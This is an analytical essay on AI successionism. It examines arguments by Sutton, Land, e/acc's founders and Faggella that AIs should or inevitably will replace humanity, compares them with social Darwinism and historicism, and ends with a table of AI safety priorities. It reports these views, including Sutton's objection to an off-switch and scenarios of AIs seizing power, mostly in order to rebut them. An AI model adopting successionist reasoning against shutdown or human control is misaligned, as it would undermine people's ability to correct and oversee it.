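The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". In *Robot* (1999), he advised humanity to give its "mind children" every advantage and to bow out once it had nothing left to contribute, though he hoped it could arrange a comfortable retirement first.

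Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from trial and reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and asked his audience to embrace it with courage and pride.

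The philosopher Nick Land goes furthest. In the 1990s he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." An essay quoted in Mind Matters (2026) says Land finds this prospect joyous. He cares about reality being known, even if the knower isn't human, and thinks people can help only by getting out of the way.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want to develop technology as fast as possible. Its co-founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced it in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Many people who use the label expect only that AI will make everyone rich. But Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't favor brains over chips as the basis for intelligence.

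The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants developers to build a "worthy successor". The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces a definition of this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. At a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By this standard, a worthy successor would have to be conscious as well as intelligent.

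| Advocate | Main reason for welcoming succession | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The machines are our children | A comfortable retirement for humans, if possible |
| Sutton | It is inevitable, and the next stage of the universe | Change should be voluntary |
| Land | Intelligence matters more than anything human | None |
| Verdon | Physics favours whatever captures more energy | No firm one |
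| Faggella | Greater minds could have greater value | The successor must be conscious and wise |

### Are AIs our children?

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton compares AIs to children. He asks whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. But parents don't need one, because a small child can't do much damage, and police and courts can restrain her once she is grown, including by imprisoning her if she commits murder.

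The engineers who train an AI may feel like its parents, but other people generally want their own children to inherit the world.

The comparison also depends on what the AI inherits. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. But libraries contain the same writing, and few people would be consoled about extinction because the libraries would survive. An AI can do much more with the writing than a library can, but it could enjoy the result only if it were conscious, and training it on human text doesn't settle whether it is.

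Moravec has a better case, because his mind children include uploaded humans. In *Mind Children* he imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the patient wakes up in a machine. If this works, the patient has survived. It would be much harder to argue that an AI trained on her letters continued her life.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Sutton, pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and said that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power, even though they were family. Sutton replied that most people already have no say over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he thinks the present is bad enough that he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s still had good reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

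Sutton also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring. If so, people who choose not to are not making a mistake, and they have no duty of kinship to step aside. Hanson also counts AIs as descendants, but he wants humans to survive alongside them.

### Do greater minds have greater worth?

Most people would save a human before a mouse, and many would cite human abilities as the reason. In a post quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), Faggella describes a kind of AI that is "above man as man is above rodents". If our abilities give us priority over mice, consistency seems to require that we give way to minds that surpass us as much as we surpass mice. This is the best argument for successionism, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

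The first difficulty is deciding which abilities make one being more valuable than another. People who value humans more than mice don't value a chess champion more than his less intelligent neighbour. They probably value humans more for their richer experiences, longer plans and closer relationships, and a being more intelligent than humans might have none of these.

Land thinks intelligence is enough. In *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog post, he argued that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete minds with any other goal. He may be right that such a mind would win, but winning wouldn't make it better. The germs in Bostrom's plague example were no better than the mammals they killed, even though they were fitter.

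A successionist can reply that germs are simple and an AI would be complex. That reply bases the case for replacement on complexity instead of fitness, and complexity also has counterexamples. Companies are complex, but Bostrom notes that we "kill" them without compunction when they no longer benefit any creature that can feel.

Some successionists argue instead from the direction of history. Sutton told Patel that the universe has gone through stages, from dust to stars to life, and that designed intelligence is the next. But a stage isn't better just because it comes later. According to current physics, the stars will eventually burn out, and nobody thinks that stage will be the best.

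The record of progress may also be misleading. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on billions of years of apparent progress. We would see the same history whether life usually succeeds or almost always fails, so our success is weak evidence that the trend is reliable.

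### If the successors are conscious

Faggella's condition avoids the objections about germs and companies, because it requires the successor to have experiences of its own. But nobody knows how to test whether an AI has experiences. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

Even if the AIs were conscious, their greater worth would be a reason to create them, not a reason to get rid of people. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a forest better than any on Earth. The commenter would be delighted if it existed and would let it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety has value too. AIs could also leave the Earth to humans and still use almost all of the Sun's light, since the planet receives only about half a billionth of it.

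A successionist who simply adds up value would want the last half-billionth as well, if machines could do more with it. This view treats people as containers for value that may be discarded when a better container is available. The same principle would permit a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

Even this successionist has a reason to wait. On Christiano's estimate, delaying space settlement by a thousand years would lose only about a millionth of the future's value. If there is a 1 percent chance that the successors feel nothing, handing them the future now would lose 1 percent of its value on average. A thousand years of research on consciousness would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance from 1 percent to 0.999 percent.

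This calculation assumes that humanity survives the wait. A commenter on Kulveit's essay doubts this, arguing that people will sooner or later discover a cheap way to destroy themselves, with or without AI. A powerful AI would at least preserve itself, so some intelligence would remain in the solar system. If humanity runs a 0.1 percent risk of destroying itself each year, ten years of waiting reduces the future's expected value by about 1 percent, and the case for a long delay no longer holds. This is a serious argument for building capable AI as a backup, perhaps one that also protects people, but it gives no reason to replace them.

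### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Successionists often accuse their critics of favouring their own kind. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over. The accusation has force because it recalls the history of racism. People once used trivial differences to deny that others mattered, and they could make the same mistake about digital minds.

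Someone can agree with Bostrom that the material a mind runs on makes no fundamental moral difference and still object to human extinction, because eight billion conscious people with plans and families would die. An impartial rule against killing conscious beings protects humans and AIs from each other.

The comparison with racism also counts against the successionists. Opponents of racism argued that nobody's claim to life or freedom depends on how their group ranks, in intelligence or anything else. Someone who says it is acceptable for AIs to replace us because they are superior relies on the kind of ranking that anti-racists rejected.

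A different reply is that some partiality is legitimate. A father may feed his own daughter before a stranger's, even though he knows she isn't objectively more important. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to our species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought it reasonable to ask a human who agreed with them which side he was on.

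This reply has limits, since people have asked the same question to enforce loyalty to a race or a nation. Partiality can justify keeping a home for humanity but not torturing a conscious AI for a small human benefit, just as love for a daughter doesn't justify hurting other children.

Vox argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, which has no preferences. It is a weaker answer to someone who speaks for future AIs, because those AIs might also be valuable to themselves.

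### The appeal to thermodynamics

The founders of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), try to derive its goal from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. England studied how matter with an outside supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. The notes claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and convert it to entropy. E/acc's goal is to help this process along.

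The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form it is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k)

where S is the entropy that a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This explains why a log burns and ash never turns back into a log.

But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, not two different futures, such as one with humans and one without. England extended it to compare different outcomes, and his version also depends on the outcomes' energies and on how easily matter can get into and out of each arrangement. A future that uses more energy may therefore be less likely than one that uses less, if it is harder to reach.

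Even if the physical claim were true, we would need a further, implausible premise to conclude that these futures are good. A kettle turns energy into heat about 20 times as fast as a human body, but that doesn't make it more valuable. Defenders of e/acc would reply that they mean growing, adaptive systems. But imagine two civilisations that grow equally fast and use equal amounts of energy, one full of happy people and the other made up of unconscious machines that build more machines. The two are equal by the thermodynamic principle, so something else must make the first one better.

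### Helping what is coming anyway

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: no government or consensus runs the world, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The second and third steps are plausible. The first is true but doesn't prove as much as he needs, since countries phased out CFCs without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth is doubtful among humans, who rarely let the most intelligent people rule, though it may hold if the gap in intelligence is very large. Someone who gave each step an independent 90 percent chance should give the conclusion only about a 66 percent chance.

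The conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because it includes humans who use AI to enhance themselves. A world of healthier and cleverer people would satisfy it, even if AI had replaced no one.

Helping AI replace humanity would be as pointless as resisting if succession were certain whatever anyone did. But if help can speed it up, opposition can probably slow it down. A related argument is that refusing to help only leaves the work to others. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, make this argument about automation in *The future of AI is already written*, where they say our only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution ourselves or wait for others to begin it. Even if they are right, who builds the technology and how carefully could matter a great deal. Delay could also be worthwhile, just as medical treatment can be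 worthwhile even though everyone eventually dies.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, in which AIs gain power because they are more intelligent, whether or not anyone consents. He also opposes the authorities who might enforce consent. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a lecture that year in which he urged people to resist centralised control of AI and rely on decentralised cooperation. Cooperation would protect people only while AIs had something to gain from it or cared about them.

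### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people adopt successionist ideas, leaving aside whether they are true. In his account, ideas compete with one another. People constantly recombine them and tend to keep and repeat the ones that relieve mental discomfort.

Kulveit argues that successionism appeals to people who build AI because it relieves several discomforts at once. They know the argument that AI could kill everyone, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and they know that technology has improved life for centuries. They may be sad about becoming obsolete and frightened of extinction, and they don't want to be on the wrong side of history. Successionism lets them see themselves as heroes on the winning side and promises a good future. Kulveit adds that AIs can also spread such ideas, since some users protect and promote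 chatbots that claim to be conscious.

In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, an e/acc supporter makes a remark that fits this account, saying the movement's ideas "pulled me out of a nihilistic rabbit hole" about the end of the universe. But a single remark can't show how common the experience is. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people closest to AI development, so a survey could compare them with everyone else. Even if the survey found a difference, the reason might be that companies attract people who already like the idea.

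The most common objection is that explaining a belief doesn't refute it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that someone could write a similar essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Another commenter mentioned Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it gives them a secret, important insight. A third wondered whether being almost certain of doom is also comfortable, since further bad news can't hurt much.

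Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he lists counter-arguments in an appendix. For example, he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some future handover might be good, then acting as if they had shown that the likely ones would be. In reply to his critics, he said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. He suspects that most successionists adopted the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards, since ethics is hard enough that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything.

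Kulveit's account of how successionism spreads is a reason to discount its popularity among engineers, but the arguments for it still need answers. Kulveit also observed that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, a reader who finds successionism less attractive after reading his essay has learned little about whether it is true.

### Influence in the AI industry

Vox's reporter saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium, as well as people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the claim. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. The company researcher who said he could accept extinction is anonymous because Faggella let the reporter name only the keynote speakers.

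Other evidence is weaker. Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream* reports Faggella's claim, made in his own LinkedIn post, that guests at an earlier symposium he held in a San Francisco mansion included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* reports that the musician Grimes and the political blogger Curtis Yarvin attended Land's party in San Francisco, but they may have gone for reasons other than agreeing with him.

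Investors have openly supported e/acc. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc writers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Verdon in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me." None of this shows that they want humans to disappear, since e/acc also stands for cheap energy and light regulation.

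Vox considers successionism highly influential. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says he often hears AI researchers express this view over dinner. In the essay that Slashdot reproduces, he estimates that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. His claims rest on his own experience, and nobody has published a count. Most AI companies say they want to align AI with human values, and OpenAI titled its November statement *People must remain in control of the future*.

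Successionists may influence policy more than they influence what people believe. Sutton told an audience in 2025 that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". A listener who does not want AI to replace humanity could still accept this claim and oppose regulation.

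## Historicism and social Darwinism as precedents

People were calling the future inevitable and asking others to accept it long before anyone built an AI. In the nineteenth century, some writers held that competition between people would improve humanity if governments left it alone, a doctrine that critics later called social Darwinism. Others, including many followers of Karl Marx, thought they had found laws that fixed the course of history. The philosopher Karl Popper called belief in such laws historicism. Both doctrines now have a bad reputation, but whether that is a reason to dismiss similar forecasts about AI depends on where the older arguments went wrong.

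### What Spencer and Sumner argued

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", believed in human progress before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Social Statics* (1851) he wrote that progress was "not an accident, but a necessity". He thought that people's abilities grow with use and that their children inherit the improvement. Because life in society exercises foresight, self-control and sympathy, he expected that over many generations people would become so well suited to living together that they would hardly need a government.

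Spencer thought state aid to the poor would slow this process by protecting people from the results of their own conduct. In one harsh passage, he wrote that the starvation of the idle and the poverty of the incapable were the decrees of "a large, far-seeing benevolence". But he accepted private charity and opposed war and colonial conquest.

Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, distinguishes this from Darwin's theory, in which variations arise by chance and selection keeps those that suit the surroundings, with no guarantee of improvement. Spencer followed the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that children inherit what their parents acquire by effort. In 1889 the biologist August Weismann reported that mice whose tails he had cut off had offspring with normal tails, and many scientists took this as a refutation of Lamarck. Without that kind of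 inheritance, Spencer had no mechanism to make progress necessary.

William Graham Sumner, who taught sociology at Yale, was less hopeful. He thought a society could have either liberty, inequality and the survival of the fittest, or equality without liberty and the survival of the unfittest. In *The Absurd Effort to Make the World Over* (1894), he told reformers that each of them was in the stream of history and "is swept along with it", and that it would overwhelm them and their experiments. But Sumner did not simply defend the rich. Leonard notes that he opposed protective tariffs and in 1909 accused the Republican Party of conspiring to use power for the benefit of plutocrats.

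Within a few decades, reformers had changed a great deal. The United States introduced a lasting federal income tax in 1913 and a national system of old-age pensions and unemployment insurance in 1935. Federal spending has risen from under 3 percent of national output in 1900 to more than 20 percent today. Sumner might have replied that these reforms did more harm than good, but they lasted. Spencer predicted this better than Sumner did, warning in *The Man Versus the State* (1884) that government was growing, though his warning is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that progress was inevitable.

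### How common was social Darwinism?

The standard account of social Darwinism is Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, first published in 1944. As Bannister summarises it, social Darwinism had two phases. In the first, people used it to defend free markets and self-reliance, and in the second, after 1896, to defend causes as varied as imperialism, eugenics and socialism. Hofstadter thought successful businessmen had taken to Darwin's language almost by instinct.

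Robert Bannister and Thomas Leonard dispute the first phase. Historians looked for American businessmen of the time who justified their wealth by citing Darwin and found hardly any. Businessmen appealed much more often to religion, the common good or the country's republican traditions. Sumner mentioned Darwin only a few times in *Folkways*, his most important treatise.

The term "social Darwinism" was also rare before 1944. Leonard reports these counts from JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals: 11 uses before 1916, 49 articles and reviews from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. The archive holds many more articles from the later years, but the rate also rose, from about 5 per 100,000 articles to 23 and then 172. In *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, Hodgson found that the early literature described neither Spencer nor Sumner as a social Darwinist, though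 Leonard counts two cases for Spencer.

Leonard accepts that a rare word doesn't prove the idea was rare. The dispute is partly about definitions. If social Darwinism means using Darwin's theory to defend free markets, the evidence favours Bannister and Leonard. If it means holding that competition improves humanity and that governments should not interfere, then Spencer held it, and he was one of the most widely read philosophers of his time. The second definition is more useful for comparison with AI, because the forecasts about AI don't depend on Darwin's authority either.

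Leonard also found that many of the reformers who wanted governments to manage the economy wanted them to manage human breeding too, which should trouble people who want to intervene. The sociologist Lester Frank Ward, one of Sumner's leading critics, distinguished change caused by random natural forces from change that people direct, and argued that society could direct its own evolution. But in 1891 he told a society of biologists that "rigid selection" should remove "the wholly unworthy elements" from the future. Leonard writes in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that the social scientists who led the movement for labour reform were especially attracted to eugenics. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people.

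People have done great harm both by trying to control selection and by abandoning those who lost in competition. Deleting a dangerous program is nothing like sterilising a person, unless the program can suffer or has interests of its own. But Bostrom's proposals would also cover ems, and an official who decided which ems could copy themselves would have the kind of power that eugenicists wanted.

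Hofstadter himself concluded that Darwinism was not inevitably a defence of competition. He thought the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who emphasised cooperation among animals, had read Darwin as logically as Sumner had. Their politics differed because they held different values. Hodgson adds that the label "social Darwinism" has deterred social scientists from considering Darwinian ideas at all. Critics who apply it to every argument about selection among AI agents could likewise deter people from considering those arguments.

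### Huxley's garden and Moore's question

The biologist T. H. Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender, but he did not think evolution should be a moral guide. In *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture at Oxford, he pointed out that the fittest are only those best suited to their surroundings. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He argued that society makes moral progress by "combating" the natural process, and should try to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

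In an introduction he added the next year, Huxley compared society to a garden. A gardener keeps out weeds and shelters plants that would die in the wild, and the garden lasts only as long as someone looks after it. Huxley did not expect it to last forever, because he thought life on Earth would eventually pass its peak and decline. He accepted that natural forces would prevail in the end, but denied that this made resistance pointless or the outcome good.

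Human sympathy is also a product of evolution, so it is hard to see how ethics could oppose evolution. Huxley answered this objection in a note, saying that ethics is part of the natural process just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. The American philosopher John Dewey went further in 1898, arguing that society is part of the environment, so the fittest person is the one who does well under society's laws and ideals. On this view, selection continues in the garden, but the gardener changes which plants it favours. Bostrom would use taxes and subsidies in the same way.

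The comparison with gardening leaves out competition between gardeners. A gardener who weeds doesn't usually lose his land to a neighbour who lets everything grow, but a country that restrains its most productive agents might lose out to one that doesn't.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a more precise objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had written in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that we call conduct good when it is relatively more evolved. Moore replied that if "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether the more evolved of two actions was also good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people do ask this question and can disagree about the answer. Moore called the attempt to define good as some natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

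A known weakness of Moore's argument is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before chemists found out that water is H₂O, people could sensibly ask whether it was. Being good and being more evolved might likewise be the same thing, but anyone who claims this needs evidence, as the chemists did, and Huxley's example of the lichens counts against it.

Moore noticed that Spencer didn't always rely on the definition, and sometimes defended more evolved conduct on the grounds that it brings more pleasure than pain. That claim avoids the fallacy, but it might be false, and someone has to check it for each new form of life that wins. Successionists who praise AI for the happiness it might feel are making a claim of this kind, while those who praise it simply as the next stage of evolution are relying on the definition.

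### Popper against historical prophecy

Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". In its preface he gave a short argument against anyone who claims to know where history is going:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how human knowledge will grow.
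3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The second premise rests on the observation that someone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. Popper claimed that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, could use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

This applies better to what people will discover than to how much progress they will make. Nobody in 1971 could have described the chips of 2021, but people could estimate how many transistors those chips would hold. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300. Doubling that number every two years, as the engineer Gordon Moore predicted in 1975, gives 77 billion after fifty years. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion, about three quarters of the predicted number.

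Popper would have called Gordon Moore's prediction a trend rather than a law. In his sense, a law holds wherever its conditions hold, while a trend depends on particular conditions and ends when they do, however long it has lasted. He gave population growth as an example of a trend that could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

Three researchers soon supplied an illustration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of estimates of the world's population. With t as the year, it is

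N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the true figure of 3 billion. It also gives nearly 27 billion for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion, and an infinite number for November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade of the paper, as people in more and more countries chose to have fewer children. The formula described the past well, but it did not predict this change because it did not account for why people have children.

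Marx's forecasts failed in a similar way. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that Marx had analysed the unrestrained capitalism of his day quite well. Marx expected workers to keep getting poorer, but they didn't, partly because trade unions and legislation changed that system. He had left politicians a smaller role, writing that a society could not skip the stages of its development but could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". People who want to protect welfare during the transition to AI because they think no one can influence its outcome give themselves much the same role.

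### What Popper's argument does to a forecast from selection

Popper accepted some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Much of the case for competitive selection has this form. If one type of agent grows faster than another and its advantage stays fixed, its share of the population approaches 100 percent. No future discovery can refute this, because it follows mathematically from the conditions.

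An unconditional prophecy also needs the advantage to last. Take a type of agent that needs 230 years to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. If there is a 5 percent chance each decade that a new law or invention removes the advantage, the chance that it lasts that long is

0.95^23 ≈ 31 percent

The 5 percent figure is invented. On Popper's view, nobody can find the true figure scientifically, because it depends on what people will learn about inspecting software, aligning AIs or defending territory in space.

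Popper's objection applies less to Assadi's calculation than to a prophecy, because Assadi states the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future and lets readers choose their own probabilities. A forecast of 60 percent is a guess, which Popper's argument doesn't rule out. The objection applies more strongly to fatalism, because to know that present effort makes no difference, a person would have to know that nobody will ever discover a way to make it matter. But people who want to intervene can't count on such a discovery.

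Popper also noticed that predictions can change what they predict. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so brought it about. If every AI company believes its rivals will race no matter what it does, each has a reason to race, and the belief comes true. But a government that takes a forecast of runaway competition seriously may act early enough to prevent it.

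### Why rivals make some choices temporary

Popper's argument does not explain why so many societies have ended up with similar armies, factories and bureaucracies if people are free to respond to new knowledge in so many ways. Dafoe published a theory of this similarity in 2015, before he turned to AI. It is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do.

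In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes how scholars came to disagree about determinism. Those who study single inventions closely see engineers and officials arguing and choosing, so they conclude that people are in control, while scholars of whole centuries see patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who correctly notices that the tide is high when the Moon is overhead, even if nobody can yet explain why.

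He explains this by arguing that selection acts at several levels. A few people can build whatever they like in a workshop, but they need money to spread it widely, so it has to survive economic competition. A society that adopts it must also survive its neighbours and, in the long run, its natural environment. Wars are rare, but governments anticipate them, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash. Military competition can therefore shape a country's decisions even during long periods of peace.

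Dafoe's main example is Japan. For more than two centuries its Tokugawa rulers restricted foreign contact, kept the samurai at the top of society and centralised the making of firearms. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan forgot how to make guns, since villagers kept many to drive off wild animals, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed and brought in a new government, which set out to learn everything it could from the West.

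Japan's case is strong evidence that one country can't opt out of competition permanently. It is also evidence that a country can do so for a very long time if it is hard to attack. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggests that Japan could opt out because it is an island, and that a people on the plains of Asia would have had much less freedom. The sea gave Japan a defensive advantage until steamships reduced it.

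Dafoe also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Britain long relied on many small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local democracy. The First World War exposed the drawbacks of this arrangement, and in 1926 Parliament voted to build a national grid. Fear of falling behind was enough to bring about this change without an invasion.

This kind of determinism passes Popper's test because it is conditional. Dafoe's mechanism is weak where military and economic competition is weak, and he accepts that military competition has declined in modern times. He is not a fatalist either. In the interview, which he gave while directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he says that people should look for places where effort has a lasting effect, rather than those where the system cancels it out.

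### A stream flowing into a valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize to automate all work, defend a stronger determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They think that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", the image that Sumner used against reformers in 1894, and they say barriers "only delay the inevitable".

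Barnett and his co-authors first argue that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

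Judging by these cases, someone will probably soon build whatever has become possible and profitable. The cases are weaker evidence about the order in which technologies appear, because nobody notices the inventions that could have come earlier. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have developed before the car. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Dafoe agrees that this matters but thinks it is difficult, since someone has to find two workable paths and foresee where both lead.

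The second argument is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation with irrigation, street grids, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a concept of zero, although it had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. However, the Aztecs had no iron tools, and Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. Spain had not invented zero itself, since Europeans learned it from India through the Arab world. Although the two societies shared much of their basic technology, Cortés and his local allies conquered the Aztec capital within two years of his arrival, with help from smallpox.

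The third argument is about attempts to stop a technology. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading in the early nineteenth century, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Catholic monarchies censored printing but could not stop Protestantism. That failure was only partial, since Spain and Italy stayed overwhelmingly Catholic. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have also partly succeeded.

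Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They answer that a cloned population would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage, so we can learn little from restraint over a single generation. This is reasonable, but it changes their claim to a conditional forecast like Dafoe's. They now hold that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is much more plausible than the claim that the future is already fixed.

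The word "delay" also makes their claim hard to test. If a ban collapses, they can count that as support, and if it holds for thirty years, they can call it a delay. Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, and a claim that a technology will arrive eventually, with no date, rules out almost nothing. The claim would be easier to test if they said how long a ban would have to last to change their minds.

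Barnett and his co-authors avoid Moore's fallacy by arguing separately that full automation is desirable, because it could bring cures, longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy. Keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that they give no evidence or argument for this claim. Listing what automation could provide doesn't show who would get it. Barnett and his co-authors end their essay with an advertisement for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

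### How far the precedents apply to AI

The failure of older claims of inevitability is limited evidence against new ones, partly because people remember the failed claims best. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville called the gradual spread of equality a providential fact that nobody could stop. Since then, the number of people who can vote has grown greatly, and hereditary privilege has declined across most of the world. Tocqueville still thought effort was useful, and he wanted leaders to educate democracy so that it would turn out well.

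Spencer was wrong that children inherit their parents' acquired skills, but a developer can copy everything an AI agent has learned into the next version. Selection among AI agents therefore has a Lamarckian element that human evolution lacks. This speeds up adaptation but does not make it progressive, because agents can learn and pass on whatever helps them compete, including ways to cheat.

Selection among people was also too slow to matter for the policies that Spencer and Sumner discussed. A type with a 1 percent advantage per generation needs about 460 generations to grow from 1 percent of a population to half. That is 11,500 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but it would be 38 years for AI agents if developers replaced them every month. Governments therefore have less reason to ignore which agents companies are copying than a government in 1890 had to ignore the effect of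 poor relief on human heredity, even if Spencer had been right about that effect.

The reforms that Sumner thought futile were national laws, such as the American income tax, passed by governments with power over the firms they regulated. No comparable authority has power over the countries now developing AI, so the success of those reforms is better evidence about what one government can do at home than about what rival countries can do together. The more relevant precedents for rival countries are Perry's arrival in Japan and the treaties that rival states have managed to keep.

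Huxley's and Moore's objections don't depend on the speed of selection or the number of governments. Even if AI agents had beaten every competitor, that would not settle whether any of them enjoyed it, or whether what they had replaced was better.

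## What the stance implies for AI safety priorities

People who choose where to work or what to fund have to decide before anyone settles these disputes. The table shows roughly how much priority someone would give to each of six kinds of work if they held only one of the views. The fatalist in the table expects selection to determine the long run whatever anyone does, but still cares about people alive now.

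| Kind of work | Fatalist | Adaptive | Initial conditions | Interventionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Medium, to prevent a sudden takeover | High, because people will have to live among AIs | High, because the first agents may shape later ones | High, but not enough alone |
| International agreements | Low | Medium, mainly to protect property | High, if countries sign early | Highest |
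| Slowing development | Low to medium, for the extra years | Medium, for time to save and insure | Medium, for time to choose well | High |
| Defensive technology | Medium, for near-term safety | High, to protect what people own | Medium | High, because safe groups need not compete |
| Human economic security | Highest | Highest | Medium | Medium |
| Welfare of digital minds | High, if they can suffer | Medium | High, because early rules may last | Medium |

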